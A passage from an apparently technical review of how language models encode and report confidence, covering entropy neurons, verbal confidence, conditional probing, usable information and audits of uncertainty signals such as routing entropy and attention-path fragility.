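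In the earlier example, the logits were 2, 1 and 0, and the entropy was 0.83 nats. If u grows from zero until the state is twice as long, the logits halve to 1, 0.5 and 0. The largest probability falls from 0.665 to 0.506, and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation. Using 25,600 tokens of web text, they fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's log-loss on the next token changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation's divisor constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two changes did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the divisor held constant, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect, so most of these neurons' influence passes through the normalisation. The researchers found similar neurons in other models,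 including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating them altered the entropy but rarely the most likely token.

The largest effect appeared in text made of 100-token passages, each written twice in a row. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident in the second copy because it can continue the passage by looking back at the first. When the researchers limited one entropy neuron to its average activation from the first copy, the entropy in the second copy fell by as much as 70%, so this neuron normally makes the model less confident. On ordinary text it works as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss on correct predictions and reducing it on confident mistakes. Limiting two other entropy neurons raised the entropy slightly, so not all entropy neurons lower confidence. A "correct" prediction in these tests is one that matches the next token of a text, which is different from a truthful answer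 to a question.

Entropy neurons suggest one reason why linear probes can read entropy. Entropy is a complicated function of the logits, but an entropy neuron adds to the hidden state along a fixed direction, and a linear probe can use a weighted sum to measure how far the state extends in that direction. This measurement would be much harder to recover from the logits. The full list of token probabilities determines it in principle, but the unembedding matrix shrinks that direction so much that rounding errors would probably swamp it.

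### Where models store the confidence they state

A model can also express its confidence in words when prompted. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, does this. They showed the model a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request, or earlier, while processing the answer.

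The experiments favour the second account. The researchers added the difference between the average hidden states for the most and least confident ratings to the state at the line break. This raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The effect was strongest around layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, the same intervention worked best at layers 30 to 35. Copying the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating, while copying between two high-confidence questions did not. The state at the line break can't depend on the request that follows it, because tokens can't attend to later tokens.

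The researchers then blocked attention between positions to trace the information's route, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the last token from attending to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to gather the information at the line break and retrieve it from there.

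Kumaran and colleagues tested whether this stored confidence only summarises the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, including their mean, minimum and variance, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the line-break state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than relying only on how readily it produced the answer.

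This result doesn't show that stated confidence predicts correctness better than output entropy does. The six summaries use only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, whereas entropy also depends on how the remaining probability was spread over other tokens. The 38% refers to the confidence the model states, not to whether its answers are right. The mean log-probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the verbal rating, so the additional information in the rating did not make it a better guide.

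### Information that the model may not use

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether the model uses its internal representation of entropy to set its output entropy. They moved hidden states along the curve they had found for entropy. If the model used this representation, moving a state to a bin one nat higher should raise the output entropy by about one nat, but it rose by about 0.01 nats in chats and 0.04 nats on web text. Moving states along the curve for surprise, however, changed the output entropy by roughly the expected amount.

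The researchers changed layers 4 to 20 in the entropy test but layers 0 to 39 in the surprise test, and later layers could have recomputed the entropy from other positions. The final-layer state determines the entropy, so some part of that state must affect it. The experiment shows only that the direction from which they could read entropy in earlier layers had little influence on it.

Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could read both correctness and stated confidence from the token right after the line break, but changing the state there had no effect on the confidence rating. Changing the state at the token just before the answer also had no effect. The final-layer state at that token determines the entropy of the answer's first token, so this information is available to the model, but the model apparently makes little use of it when rating its own answer.

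A correctness probe also doesn't necessarily rely on entropy, even if entropy can be read from the same hidden state. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares semantic entropy with correctness probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. Semantic entropy from five samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, while the probes reached between 0.77 and 0.92, so they can hardly have relied on semantic entropy alone.

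## How is redundancy between two confidence signals measured?

Redundancy between two confidence signals depends on how both relate to correctness, so a high correlation between them is not enough to show that one is dispensable. A correctness probe and an entropy score are likely to be correlated because probes can often estimate entropy from hidden states.

### Cases with the same correlation

Suppose a probe score P is high for half of a model's answers and low for the other half. Answers with high P are right 90% of the time, and answers with low P are right 50% of the time. Let E be an entropy signal with its sign reversed, so that high E means low entropy and high confidence. E agrees with P on 80% of the answers in each half, which gives a correlation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both signals are high for 40% of all answers, both are low for another 40%, and they disagree on the remaining 20%,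 split evenly between the two directions.

In case A, E is independent of correctness given P. Of the answers with high E, 80% also have high P, so their accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

and the accuracy of answers with low E is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. On its own, E looks like a useful confidence score. But once P is high, the answer is right 90% of the time whatever E is, and once P is low, 50% of the time.

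In case B, answers with high P are right 95% of the time if E is high and 70% if E is low. Answers with low P are right 70% of the time if E is high and 45% if E is low. The accuracy at each level of P is unchanged, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90 and 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50. The correlation between P and E is still 0.6, but E now changes the estimate for every answer.

Conditional mutual information measures how much E adds. With T for correctness, as before,

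I(T; E | P) = H(T | P) − H(T | P, E)

Each term averages the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome over the groups that the signals define. An outcome with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats and one with probability 0.5 has 0.693, so in both cases

H(T | P) = 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.509

In case A, adding E leaves this number where it was, and the conditional mutual information is zero. In case B,

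H(T | P, E) = 0.4 × 0.199 + 0.1 × 0.611 + 0.1 × 0.611 + 0.4 × 0.688 = 0.477

so E adds about 0.032 nats.

The two cases also differ in how good E is alone. In case B, it separates accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50, exactly as P does. A third case, C, shows that the correlation and each signal's separate accuracy are together not enough to determine whether one signal is redundant given the other.

| Case | Both high (40%) | P high, E low (10%) | P low, E high (10%) | Both low (40%) | Accuracy for high and low E | Added by E (nats) |
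|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82, 0.58 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.032 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.82, 0.58 | 0.032 |

Cases A and C have the same correlation between the signals and the same accuracy for each signal alone, but E adds nothing to P in case A and adds as much in case C as in case B. In case C, high E means the answer is more likely to be correct when P is high and less likely when P is low.

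H(T | P) is the lowest log-loss that any predictor using only P can reach, so the conditional mutual information of 0.032 nats is the amount by which an ideal predictor's log-loss falls when it also receives E. Its Brier score improves by the average squared change in the predicted probability, which is 0.010 in cases B and C.

The value depends on the baseline, and a richer baseline can raise or lower it. In case A, E alone carries 0.035 nats of information about correctness, and conditioning on P reduces this to zero. The value rises instead if, for example, an answer is right exactly when two coin flips match. Neither flip alone gives any information about whether the answer is right, but once the first is known, the second determines it. A signal that adds nothing beyond the maximum softmax probability might therefore add something beyond the full list of logits.

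### Usable information

An ideal predictor knows the true probability of a right answer for every combination of signals. Nobody can estimate all these probabilities when one of the signals is a hidden state with 4,096 entries. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal predictor with the best member of a chosen set V, the predictive family. V might contain all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain size. The entropy relative to this family is the lowest average log-loss any member can reach (strictly, the greatest lower bound):

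H_V(T | X) = min over f in V of the average of −ln f[X](T)

Here f[X](T) is the probability that predictor f gives to the actual outcome T after receiving X. The usable information in X is the reduction in this loss compared with predicting without X:

I_V(X → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | X)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. For smaller families, Xu and colleagues require that a predictor can always ignore X, as a logistic regression can by setting the weight of X to zero. This condition guarantees that usable information is never negative.

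Processing a signal can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, intercepted encrypted messages contain everything needed to work out the sender's plans, given unlimited computation, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. Decrypting the messages adds a great deal of usable information without adding mutual information. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high mutual information with a property but low usable information about it if the encoding is highly nonlinear. For a linear probe on the final hidden state, entropy can therefore add usable information even though I(T; E | h) = 0.

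Case C shows how much the choice of family V matters. Suppose V contains the logistic regressions on a weighted sum of P and E. The best one gives E a weight of exactly zero, because a fitted logistic regression must reproduce the overall accuracy of answers with high E, which is 0.82, and P alone already implies 0.82. E therefore adds nothing within this family, although it holds 0.032 nats. A regression that also includes the product of P and E can recover all 0.032 nats. In case B, the weighted sum alone recovers about 0.029 of the 0.032 nats.

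Xu and colleagues also bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but it is loose for effects of this size. With 10,000 answers, and predictions that stay between 0.01 and 0.99, one of its two terms alone is 0.25 nats at 95% confidence. Researchers therefore usually estimate the uncertainty by resampling their data.

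### Conditional probing

To measure what one signal adds to another within a family, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes. The first receives the baseline B joined to the signal S, and the second receives B joined to a vector of zeros of the same length. If performance is the negative of the log-loss, the difference between the two estimates the conditional usable information:

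I_V(S → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, S)

Any constant would work in place of the zeros. To test whether entropy is redundant given a hidden state, a researcher would use the hidden state as B and entropy as S. Swapping them measures what the hidden state adds to entropy.

An older method trains a separate probe on each signal and subtracts P's performance from E's. In case B, P and E each reduce the log-loss by 0.102 nats alone, so the difference is zero and E looks unnecessary. In case A, the difference is 0.035 − 0.102 = −0.067, which shows only that E is the weaker signal.

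Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they studied where language models hold grammatical information. They trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from the layers of ELMo, an early language model. When they simply subtracted an embedding baseline, 0.20 bits remained at the first layer above the embeddings and 0.16 at the second. When they instead gave the embeddings to both probes, the values were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the embeddings already supplied.

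### Nested models, offsets, residuals and shared errors

Conditional probing compares two nested models, where the larger has all the inputs of the smaller plus the new signal. The researcher fits both on the same answers and scores them on others. In case B, if both models were perfectly fitted, adding the signal would lower the log-loss from 0.509 to 0.477 and raise the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79. AUROC doesn't change if calibration improves but the order of the scores stays the same. It also averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so a signal that helps with only a small group of answers barely changes it.

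An improvement in log-loss doesn't prove that the added signal contains new information. Suppose a model always divides its probability between "yes" and "no". Entropy is then a function of the larger probability, so it is redundant given that probability. But if accuracy rises with the larger probability along a curve that logistic regression can't fit, adding entropy changes the shape of the fitted curve and may improve the log-loss. A baseline flexible enough to fit the accuracy curve from the larger probability alone would remove the gain.

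A fixed-offset model keeps the baseline prediction and learns only a correction to it, on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of new prediction = log-odds of baseline prediction + correction

In case B, the baseline gives answers with high P a probability of 0.90, or log-odds of 2.20. If E is low, a correction of −1.35 lowers the log-odds to 0.85, which is a probability of 0.70. This way, the larger model doesn't have to relearn what the baseline already predicts well. However, if the correction may also depend on P, it can fix faults in the baseline without using E. A fair comparison therefore needs a second correction that is equally flexible but doesn't use E. A correction that is too simple can also miss a signal, for the same reason as the regression in case C.

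Residualising means predicting E from P, subtracting the prediction and testing whether the remainder still separates right from wrong answers. Regression makes the remainder uncorrelated with P, but the two may still be dependent. In case A, code high as 1 and low as 0. The average of E is then 0.8 when P is high and 0.2 when P is low, which leaves these residuals:

| Group | Share of answers | Residual | Accuracy |
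|---|---|---|---|
| P high, E low | 10% | −0.8 | 0.90 |
| Both low | 40% | −0.2 | 0.50 |
| Both high | 40% | +0.2 | 0.90 |
| P low, E high | 10% | +0.8 | 0.50 |

In case A, each residual value occurs with only one value of P, so the residual determines P. Its AUROC is 0.57 even though E adds nothing. The average residual is the same for right and wrong answers, so comparing averages would have given the correct result here. That comparison would fail in case C, where the averages are also equal but E is informative.

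Researchers also compare which errors two signals catch. Suppose an operator has 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and flags every answer with a low score. In case A, E catches 10 errors that P misses, and P catches 50 that E misses. In case B, each catches 30 that the other misses. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers, checks whether these two counts differ. It would find a clear difference in case A and none in case B. The test doesn't measure redundancy, and the counts also omit the right answers that each signal flags. Measuring redundancy requires comparing error rates at a fixed value of P. In case A, where E is redundant, the error rate among answers with high P is 10% whether E is low or high. In case B, where E is useful, it is 30% with low E and 5% with high E.

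### Why a useful signal can make a fitted model worse

Real predictors fall short of the ideal ones, and the shortfall affects every comparison of log-loss. Let L(f_P) be the expected log-loss of a fitted predictor that uses P, and L(f_PE) that of one that uses both signals. Each equals the loss of the corresponding ideal predictor plus an excess, which can't be negative:

L(f_P) = H(T | P) + e_P

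L(f_PE) = H(T | P, E) + e_PE

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gain from adding E:

L(f_P) − L(f_PE) = I(T; E | P) + e_P − e_PE

The observed gain is thus the conditional information plus the difference between the two predictors' excess losses. It equals the conditional information only if those excess losses are equal.

Suppose that in case B the smaller predictor is perfect and the larger one is wrong only on the 10% of answers with high P and low E. It assigns them a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.70, perhaps because few of them appeared in its training data. This raises its log-loss by 0.046 nats, averaged over all answers. E still carries 0.032 nats of information beyond P, but the measured gain is 0.032 − 0.046 = −0.014 nats. Conversely, if P is a poor input for the chosen family, e_P is large, and adding a redundant E may reduce the excess loss and produce a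 positive gain.

Adding inputs usually makes a predictor harder to fit. For a correctly specified logistic regression and a large sample, each estimated weight adds about 1/(2n) nats to the expected log-loss, where n is the number of training examples. With 8,000 examples, twenty useless inputs add about 0.00125 nats. This is negligible compared with the 0.032 nats in case B, but it can hide an effect of 0.001 nats.

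### An audit of routing entropy in image classifiers

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied several of these methods to one signal in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, then tested how sensitive the methods were. They trained two small image-classifier architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small images in 10 and 100 categories, respectively. The results aren't direct evidence about language models, but the same design can be used for them.

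Each layer in these networks takes a weighted mixture of earlier hidden states, with weights that depend on the image, instead of simply adding its update to the previous state. Routing entropy is the entropy of these weights, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is high when a layer draws evenly on many earlier states, which could easily be taken for a sign of uncertainty. The researchers tested whether routing entropy helps predict correctness once c, the probability of the top class, is known.

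In their first test, the researchers sorted 10,000 test images into 15 bins of similar confidence. Within each bin, they compared accuracy between the images in the lowest and highest thirds of average routing entropy, and they recorded the largest gap in any bin. To estimate the gap expected by chance, they shuffled the routing entropies within each bin 5,000 times. This roughly preserves the link between routing entropy and confidence and breaks only the link between routing entropy and correctness at a given confidence. Shuffling separately for high and low P would change the accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70 in case B to 0.90 each, and would change nothing in case A.

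One of the networks showed a gap of 0.345, and only 3.8% of the reassignments produced a gap at least as large, so a paper based on this network alone could have reported a discovery. Two networks with the same architecture, trained from other random seeds, had gaps of 0.132 and 0.100, with p-values of 0.48 and 0.70. Another network had a p-value of 0.049, but the same architecture trained from two other seeds had p-values of 0.93 and 0.75. With 30 tests, chance alone would produce 1.5 results below 0.05 on average, and no result passed the corrected threshold of 0.05/30.

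The second test trained predictors of correctness on held-out folds of the same images. It used 24 networks: two architectures, two datasets, two variants of the routing mechanism and three seeds. For each network, the researchers fitted three predictors:

- one with confidence and the routing entropies of all layers, between 8 and 23 numbers;
- one with confidence and zeros, as in conditional probing;
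- one with confidence and the routing entropies of a randomly chosen other image.

Each predictor was either a small neural network or a logistic regression on confidence alone, whichever did better on validation data. The predictor with real routing entropies had a log-loss 0.30 thousandths of a nat lower than the one with shuffled entropies (95% interval 0.10 to 0.54), but 1.28 thousandths higher than the one with confidence alone (0.45 to 2.36). These differences imply that adding shuffled entropies raised log-loss by about 1.58 thousandths, so the real entropies only worsened predictions less than noise did.

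Shuffling routing entropy across all images is a misleading control because it removes the entropy's correlation with confidence as well as any connection to correctness. Real routing entropies can therefore help a predictor use confidence better than shuffled ones do, even if they contain no information about correctness beyond what confidence provides. A researcher who ran only this control would have concluded that routing entropy carries extra information.

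The result also depended on how the fitting was done. An earlier version of the analysis, on 23 networks, favoured routing entropy by 19.9 thousandths of a nat, although the interval included zero. In that version, accuracy determined when training stopped, test images influenced the scaling of the inputs, and entropies were shuffled between the training and test data. After these choices were corrected, the difference for the same 23 networks was 1.3 thousandths of a nat in the other direction.

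By the gain identity, a worse log-loss doesn't prove that routing entropy is uninformative. To estimate how much information their predictors could have missed, Liang, Guo and colleagues replaced the real correctness labels with simulated ones that contained a routing effect of known size. They kept each image's confidence, gave it the routing entropies of an image with similar confidence, and drew its simulated label from a formula that used the confidence and the new entropies. They set the effect's size so that an ideal predictor would gain 0.010 nats.

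The fitted predictor recovered between 24% and 59% of this, depending on the architecture and dataset. With an effect of 0.005 nats, it recovered between 6% and 32% in three settings and did worse than the confidence-only predictor in the fourth. A simpler predictor, which smoothed accuracy over confidence and one summary of the routing entropies, demonstrated the identity even more plainly. The researchers injected a different effect of 0.002 nats, suited to that summary, but adding the summary still raised the log-loss by 0.0014 to 0.0029.

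These predictors could therefore miss an effect of a few thousandths of a nat in the real data. The recovery rates apply only to the particular effects that the researchers injected. The effect injected for the full set of entropies was an interaction between two combinations of layers, and a simpler effect might have been easier to find. Some dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. The audit cites a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that no test of conditional independence can control its false alarms for every continuous distribution and still detect a dependence more often than it raises false alarms.

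Confidence is only one number, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the full list of logits as the baseline. Adding routing entropies raised the log-loss by 0.87 thousandths, with an interval from −0.05 to 2.46, so it remains unclear whether they add information beyond the logits. On CIFAR-100 the measured difference was exactly zero in all 12 networks because the selection procedure rejected the neural network every time and used a logistic regression that never received the routing entropies.

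The researchers then tried a fixed-offset model on simulated CIFAR-100 labels. The model kept the logistic regression fixed and learned a correction to it. They also fitted a control correction that did not use routing entropies. The model detected the injected effects but recovered only 8% of 0.010 nats in one setting and 23% in the other. The researchers had decided beforehand to require an average of 25%, so they did not run the model on the real labels.

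### A residual test in language models

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, used residuals to test a signal that comes from disturbing the model. They have the model write an answer, then switch off a random 15% of the attention heads in one layer, on average, and recompute the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They repeat this with 40 random selections. At each token, the fragility is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions:

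MI = H(average of p₁ … p₄₀) − average of H(p₁) … H(p₄₀)

If one of two selections gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average distribution is 0.5 and 0.5, and the fragility is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both selections give 0.5 and 0.5, the average distribution is the same but the fragility is zero, because the selections agree. The final score reduces the fragility when the competing tokens have similar meanings, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and then averages the result over the answer.

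Fragility and ordinary entropy are strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 on one dataset. Kim and colleagues therefore regressed the fragility score on the answer's probability and entropy, and measured how well the residual detected errors on held-out questions. They also measured how much adding the fragility score to a logistic regression on probability and entropy raised its AUROC. The model receives a text that contains the answer in BabiQA, CoQA and SQuAD, but has to answer from memory in TriviaQA. The brackets give 95% intervals.

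| Dataset | Residual AUROC, Qwen3-4B | Residual AUROC, Qwen3-8B | Change in AUROC, Qwen3-4B | Change in AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 0.589 [0.547, 0.627] | 0.603 [0.558, 0.641] | +0.020 [0.008, 0.032] | +0.019 [0.009, 0.029] |
| CoQA | 0.549 [0.501, 0.595] | 0.517 [0.472, 0.560] | +0.018 [0.005, 0.031] | +0.007 [−0.000, 0.015] |
| SQuAD | 0.550 [0.516, 0.584] | 0.543 [0.504, 0.586] | +0.007 [−0.000, 0.015] | +0.004 [−0.006, 0.014] |
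| TriviaQA | 0.495 [0.465, 0.524] | 0.511 [0.475, 0.547] | −0.001 [−0.003, 0.000] | +0.002 [−0.002, 0.006] |

Kim and colleagues count the signal as distinct when the interval for the residual AUROC excludes 0.5, which it does in five of the six combinations of model and supplied-text dataset. But for Qwen3-4B on SQuAD, the result depended on which heads were switched off. A second random draw of heads gave a residual AUROC of 0.501, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.535, and raised the regression's AUROC by only 0.001. Since a redundant signal reached a residual AUROC of 0.57 in case A, values between 0.54 and 0.60 are weak evidence of distinctness by themselves. Adding the signal clearly raises the regression's AUROC in only three of the six combinations, two of them on BabiQA, a set of short artificial stories. The evidence that the signal is distinct is reasonably good for those three,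 although a more flexible baseline might reduce the gains.

The choice of control variables can also decide the outcome of a residual test in advance. Kim and colleagues ran a second version of the test that controlled for the two entropies in the formula for MI. Because MI is the difference between them, a linear regression on both predicts it perfectly and leaves a residual of zero, however informative MI may be. Each control looks reasonable on its own. The entropy of the average distribution, for instance, has a rank correlation of at least 0.967 with ordinary entropy, so it could easily seem like a safe control for output uncertainty.

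After this control, only the adjustment for similar meanings remains. Its residual AUROC was 0.603 on BabiQA and 0.513 on CoQA, where the interval included 0.5. The researchers use the CoQA figure only to judge this adjustment. Treating it as a test of the whole score would wrongly suggest that fragility adds nothing to entropy on CoQA.

When fragility and entropy flagged the same number of BabiQA answers, fragility alone caught about as many errors as entropy alone, and McNemar's test found no significant difference (p = 0.26). As in case B, fragility could still be a useful signal. Among answers to which Qwen3-4B gave an above-median probability, 31% of the fragile ones were wrong, compared with 10% of the others. But a similar split on TriviaQA gave a larger gap, 28 percentage points, although the residual test found nothing there. Dividing answers at the median leaves a wide range of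 probabilities in each half, and the fragile answers may be the less probable ones within that half.

An average over all answers can hide a benefit limited to some of them. When Kim and colleagues added fragility to a logistic regression on answer probability and entropy, error rates at 70%, 80% and 90% coverage did not change detectably. They then kept the more probable half of the answers and discarded the more fragile half of those. On BabiQA, this cut the error rate from 16.0% to 5.6%, while discarding the higher-entropy half instead cut it to 9.2%. On CoQA, the rate fell from 13.6% to 7.2% with fragility and to 10.8% with entropy. On TriviaQA, entropy did slightly better. The regression gave fragility the same weight for all answers, so the weight could not be higher where the answer probability was high.

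## What do hidden states reveal about correctness that output entropy does not?

A hidden state can hold much more information about correctness than the entropy computed from it. Researchers usually measure the difference by comparing a predictor that uses only output-side signals with one that also uses hidden states. The reported gains from adding hidden states range from nothing measurable to more than 0.2 AUROC, largely because studies differ so much in which output-side signals they include.

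### Adding hidden states to output features

Liang and colleagues tested three models on 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. TriviaQA contains general trivia, PopQA asks for facts about named people, places and works, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. For each question, the model wrote one answer by greedy decoding and 20 more by sampling. The researchers then gave a classifier increasingly large sets of features:

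- eight features of the sampled answers, including semantic entropy, the number of different meanings and the share of samples with the most common meaning;
- these eight plus ten features of the greedy answer's token probabilities, including mean token entropy, the mean maximum softmax probability and how much the entropy varied along the answer;
- these eighteen plus the compressed hidden state at the last answer token;
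- all of these plus summaries of the attention patterns and of the size of each layer's update.

The table compares the second set, which contains only output features, with the third. All values are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Dataset | Model | Output features | With hidden state | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.884 | 0.908 | +0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.893 | 0.897 | +0.004 |
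| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.894 | 0.899 | +0.005 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.929 | 0.965 | +0.036 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.906 | 0.912 | +0.006 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.899 | 0.907 | +0.008 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.803 | 0.807 | +0.004 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.800 | 0.797 | −0.003 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |

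For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, the hidden state cuts the share of right–wrong answer pairs that the classifier misorders from 7.1% to 3.5%. For the other two models, no gain exceeds 0.008. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. But the Llama model is also instruction-tuned, and its gains are similar to those of the base Qwen model, so tuning alone can't explain the larger gain.

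The researchers averaged these values over five random seeds but gave no intervals. Extra features can't hurt an ideal predictor, yet the AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.005 in three of the 27 steps from one feature set to the next. These drops give a rough idea of the noise, so gains of 0.004 to 0.008 are hard to tell from noise, while gains of 0.024 and 0.036 are several times larger.

The hidden state added almost nothing on MMLU, where every answer is a single letter. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the outputs. Another possible reason is that they used only a logistic regression for MMLU, whereas for the other datasets they added a small neural network, which can extract more from a hidden state.

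The baseline includes 20 extra samples per question, so it contains far more information than entropy alone. The hidden state would probably add more to a baseline of only mean token entropy. But the experiment can't show that entropy is redundant given the hidden state, because every feature set that contains the hidden state also contains the entropies. To test this, the researchers would have to remove the entropies from the third set and see whether the AUROC falls.

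They checked the gains with a fixed-offset model, which used the hidden state to correct the output-feature predictor. The improvements agreed with those from the nested feature sets.

### Confident errors

Filtering answers by entropy still lets through wrong answers that the model gave with high probability. Liang and colleagues found that hidden states helped most with these. They discarded answers whose maximum softmax probability fell below a cutoff, raised the cutoff step by step, and scored how well each classifier found the remaining errors. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a classifier can flag most of the errors without flagging many right answers. A random classifier's score is about equal to the error rate.

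All the classifiers did worse as the cutoff rose. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the classifier that used the hidden state stayed ahead, and its lead over the output-feature classifiers grew. On MMLU, the curves crossed.

Raising the cutoff removes most of the variation in maximum probability and, with it, much of the variation in entropy, so it comes close to comparing answers at a fixed value of the output signal. The errors that a classifier can still find must differ from right answers in some other way. But selecting answers by maximum probability also weakens the output features. Any additional signal with independent information would therefore gain an advantage over them, even if it had no special connection to confident errors. The gain is also uncertain at the highest cutoffs, where some comparisons contained fewer than 50 wrong answers.

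### Strong and weak directions of the unembedding

The extra information in the hidden state might never reach the logits, because the unembedding matrix shrinks some directions almost to zero. Or it might reach the logits and disappear only when a few summary features replace the full list of probabilities.

To distinguish these possibilities, Liang and colleagues ranked the directions of the hidden state by how strongly they affect the logits, using a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix. They kept the strongest directions that together account for 99% of the matrix's variance and called the rest the tail. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the tail has 145 of the 3,584 dimensions, or 4%, but holds 22.3% of the hidden state's squared length. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tail has 134 of 4,096 dimensions and holds 4.4% of the squared length.

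On TriviaQA, a probe that read only the tail, the weakly expressed directions of the hidden state, predicted correctness well. But a probe on the whole hidden state was barely better than one on the strong directions, so the tail was nearly redundant given the rest. The tail may predict correctness because entropy neurons write along weakly expressed directions. If the tail reflects entropy, it will also correlate with correctness.

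These results favour the second possibility, that the information reaches the logits but the summary features lose it. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the strong part still contains 96% of the dimensions. Removing 145 random directions might make just as little difference, and testing this would have made the comparison more informative.

### Predicting correctness before the answer

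The gains can look much larger early in a model's reasoning. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin gave it artificial logic questions that list facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question.

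Kirin used the first 48 tokens of each answer and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. It averaged the hidden states over the prompt and these tokens at three layers in each of the four loops, which gave 24,576 numbers per answer. It then compressed these numbers and passed them to a logistic regression. The baseline used the mean and minimum log-probability of the 48 tokens.

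On 412 answers to 165 held-out questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and the baseline 0.515. The difference is 0.243, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365, which is wide because only 45 of the answers were wrong. Before generating the data, Kirin set the rules for choosing the cut and for detecting a stated answer, so the gain doesn't come from picking a favourable cut afterwards.

The baseline used the mean negative log-probability over 48 tokens, not entropy itself. When a model samples a token, its expected negative log-probability equals the entropy of the distribution, so this mean is a noisy estimate of the mean token entropy. Averaging the entropies directly would remove the noise and might predict correctness somewhat better. A more basic problem is that early tokens may have little to do with the answer. In an example from Kirin, the model starts by repeating the facts and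 rules from the question, and its certainty while copying them is weak evidence of whether it will draw the right conclusion.

An older test by Kirin did include entropy. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the baseline combined length, mean log-probability, mean token entropy and entropy at the last position. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 (0.021 to 0.112). But if the correct number appeared before the final-answer line, the probe's input ended where that number first appeared, so the input's length depended partly on whether the answer was right.

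The labels were also flawed because the model could write at most 224 tokens and often ran out before finishing. On other GSM8K problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under this limit, compared with 94.2% of the readable answers when the limit was 448. A probe could therefore score well by predicting which answers would run too long.

### Question difficulty

A probe can also predict correctness by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about the particular answer. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 75% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. A score that only separates easy from hard questions has an AUROC of 0.70. But if the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, both answers get the same score.

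In Kirin's logic task, the number of rules needed for the proof and the length of the prompt together predicted correctness almost this well, with an AUROC of 0.686. When Kirin added both to the log-probabilities, the gain from hidden states fell to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162.

To run this check, Kirin first had to repair the combined probe. The earlier version joined the hidden states to the baseline's surface features and compressed everything together with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Because there were 24,576 hidden-state entries and only a handful of surface features, the compression discarded almost all of the surface features. In one dataset they kept 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe performed just like a probe on hidden states alone. The repaired version compresses only the hidden states and adds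 the surface features afterwards.

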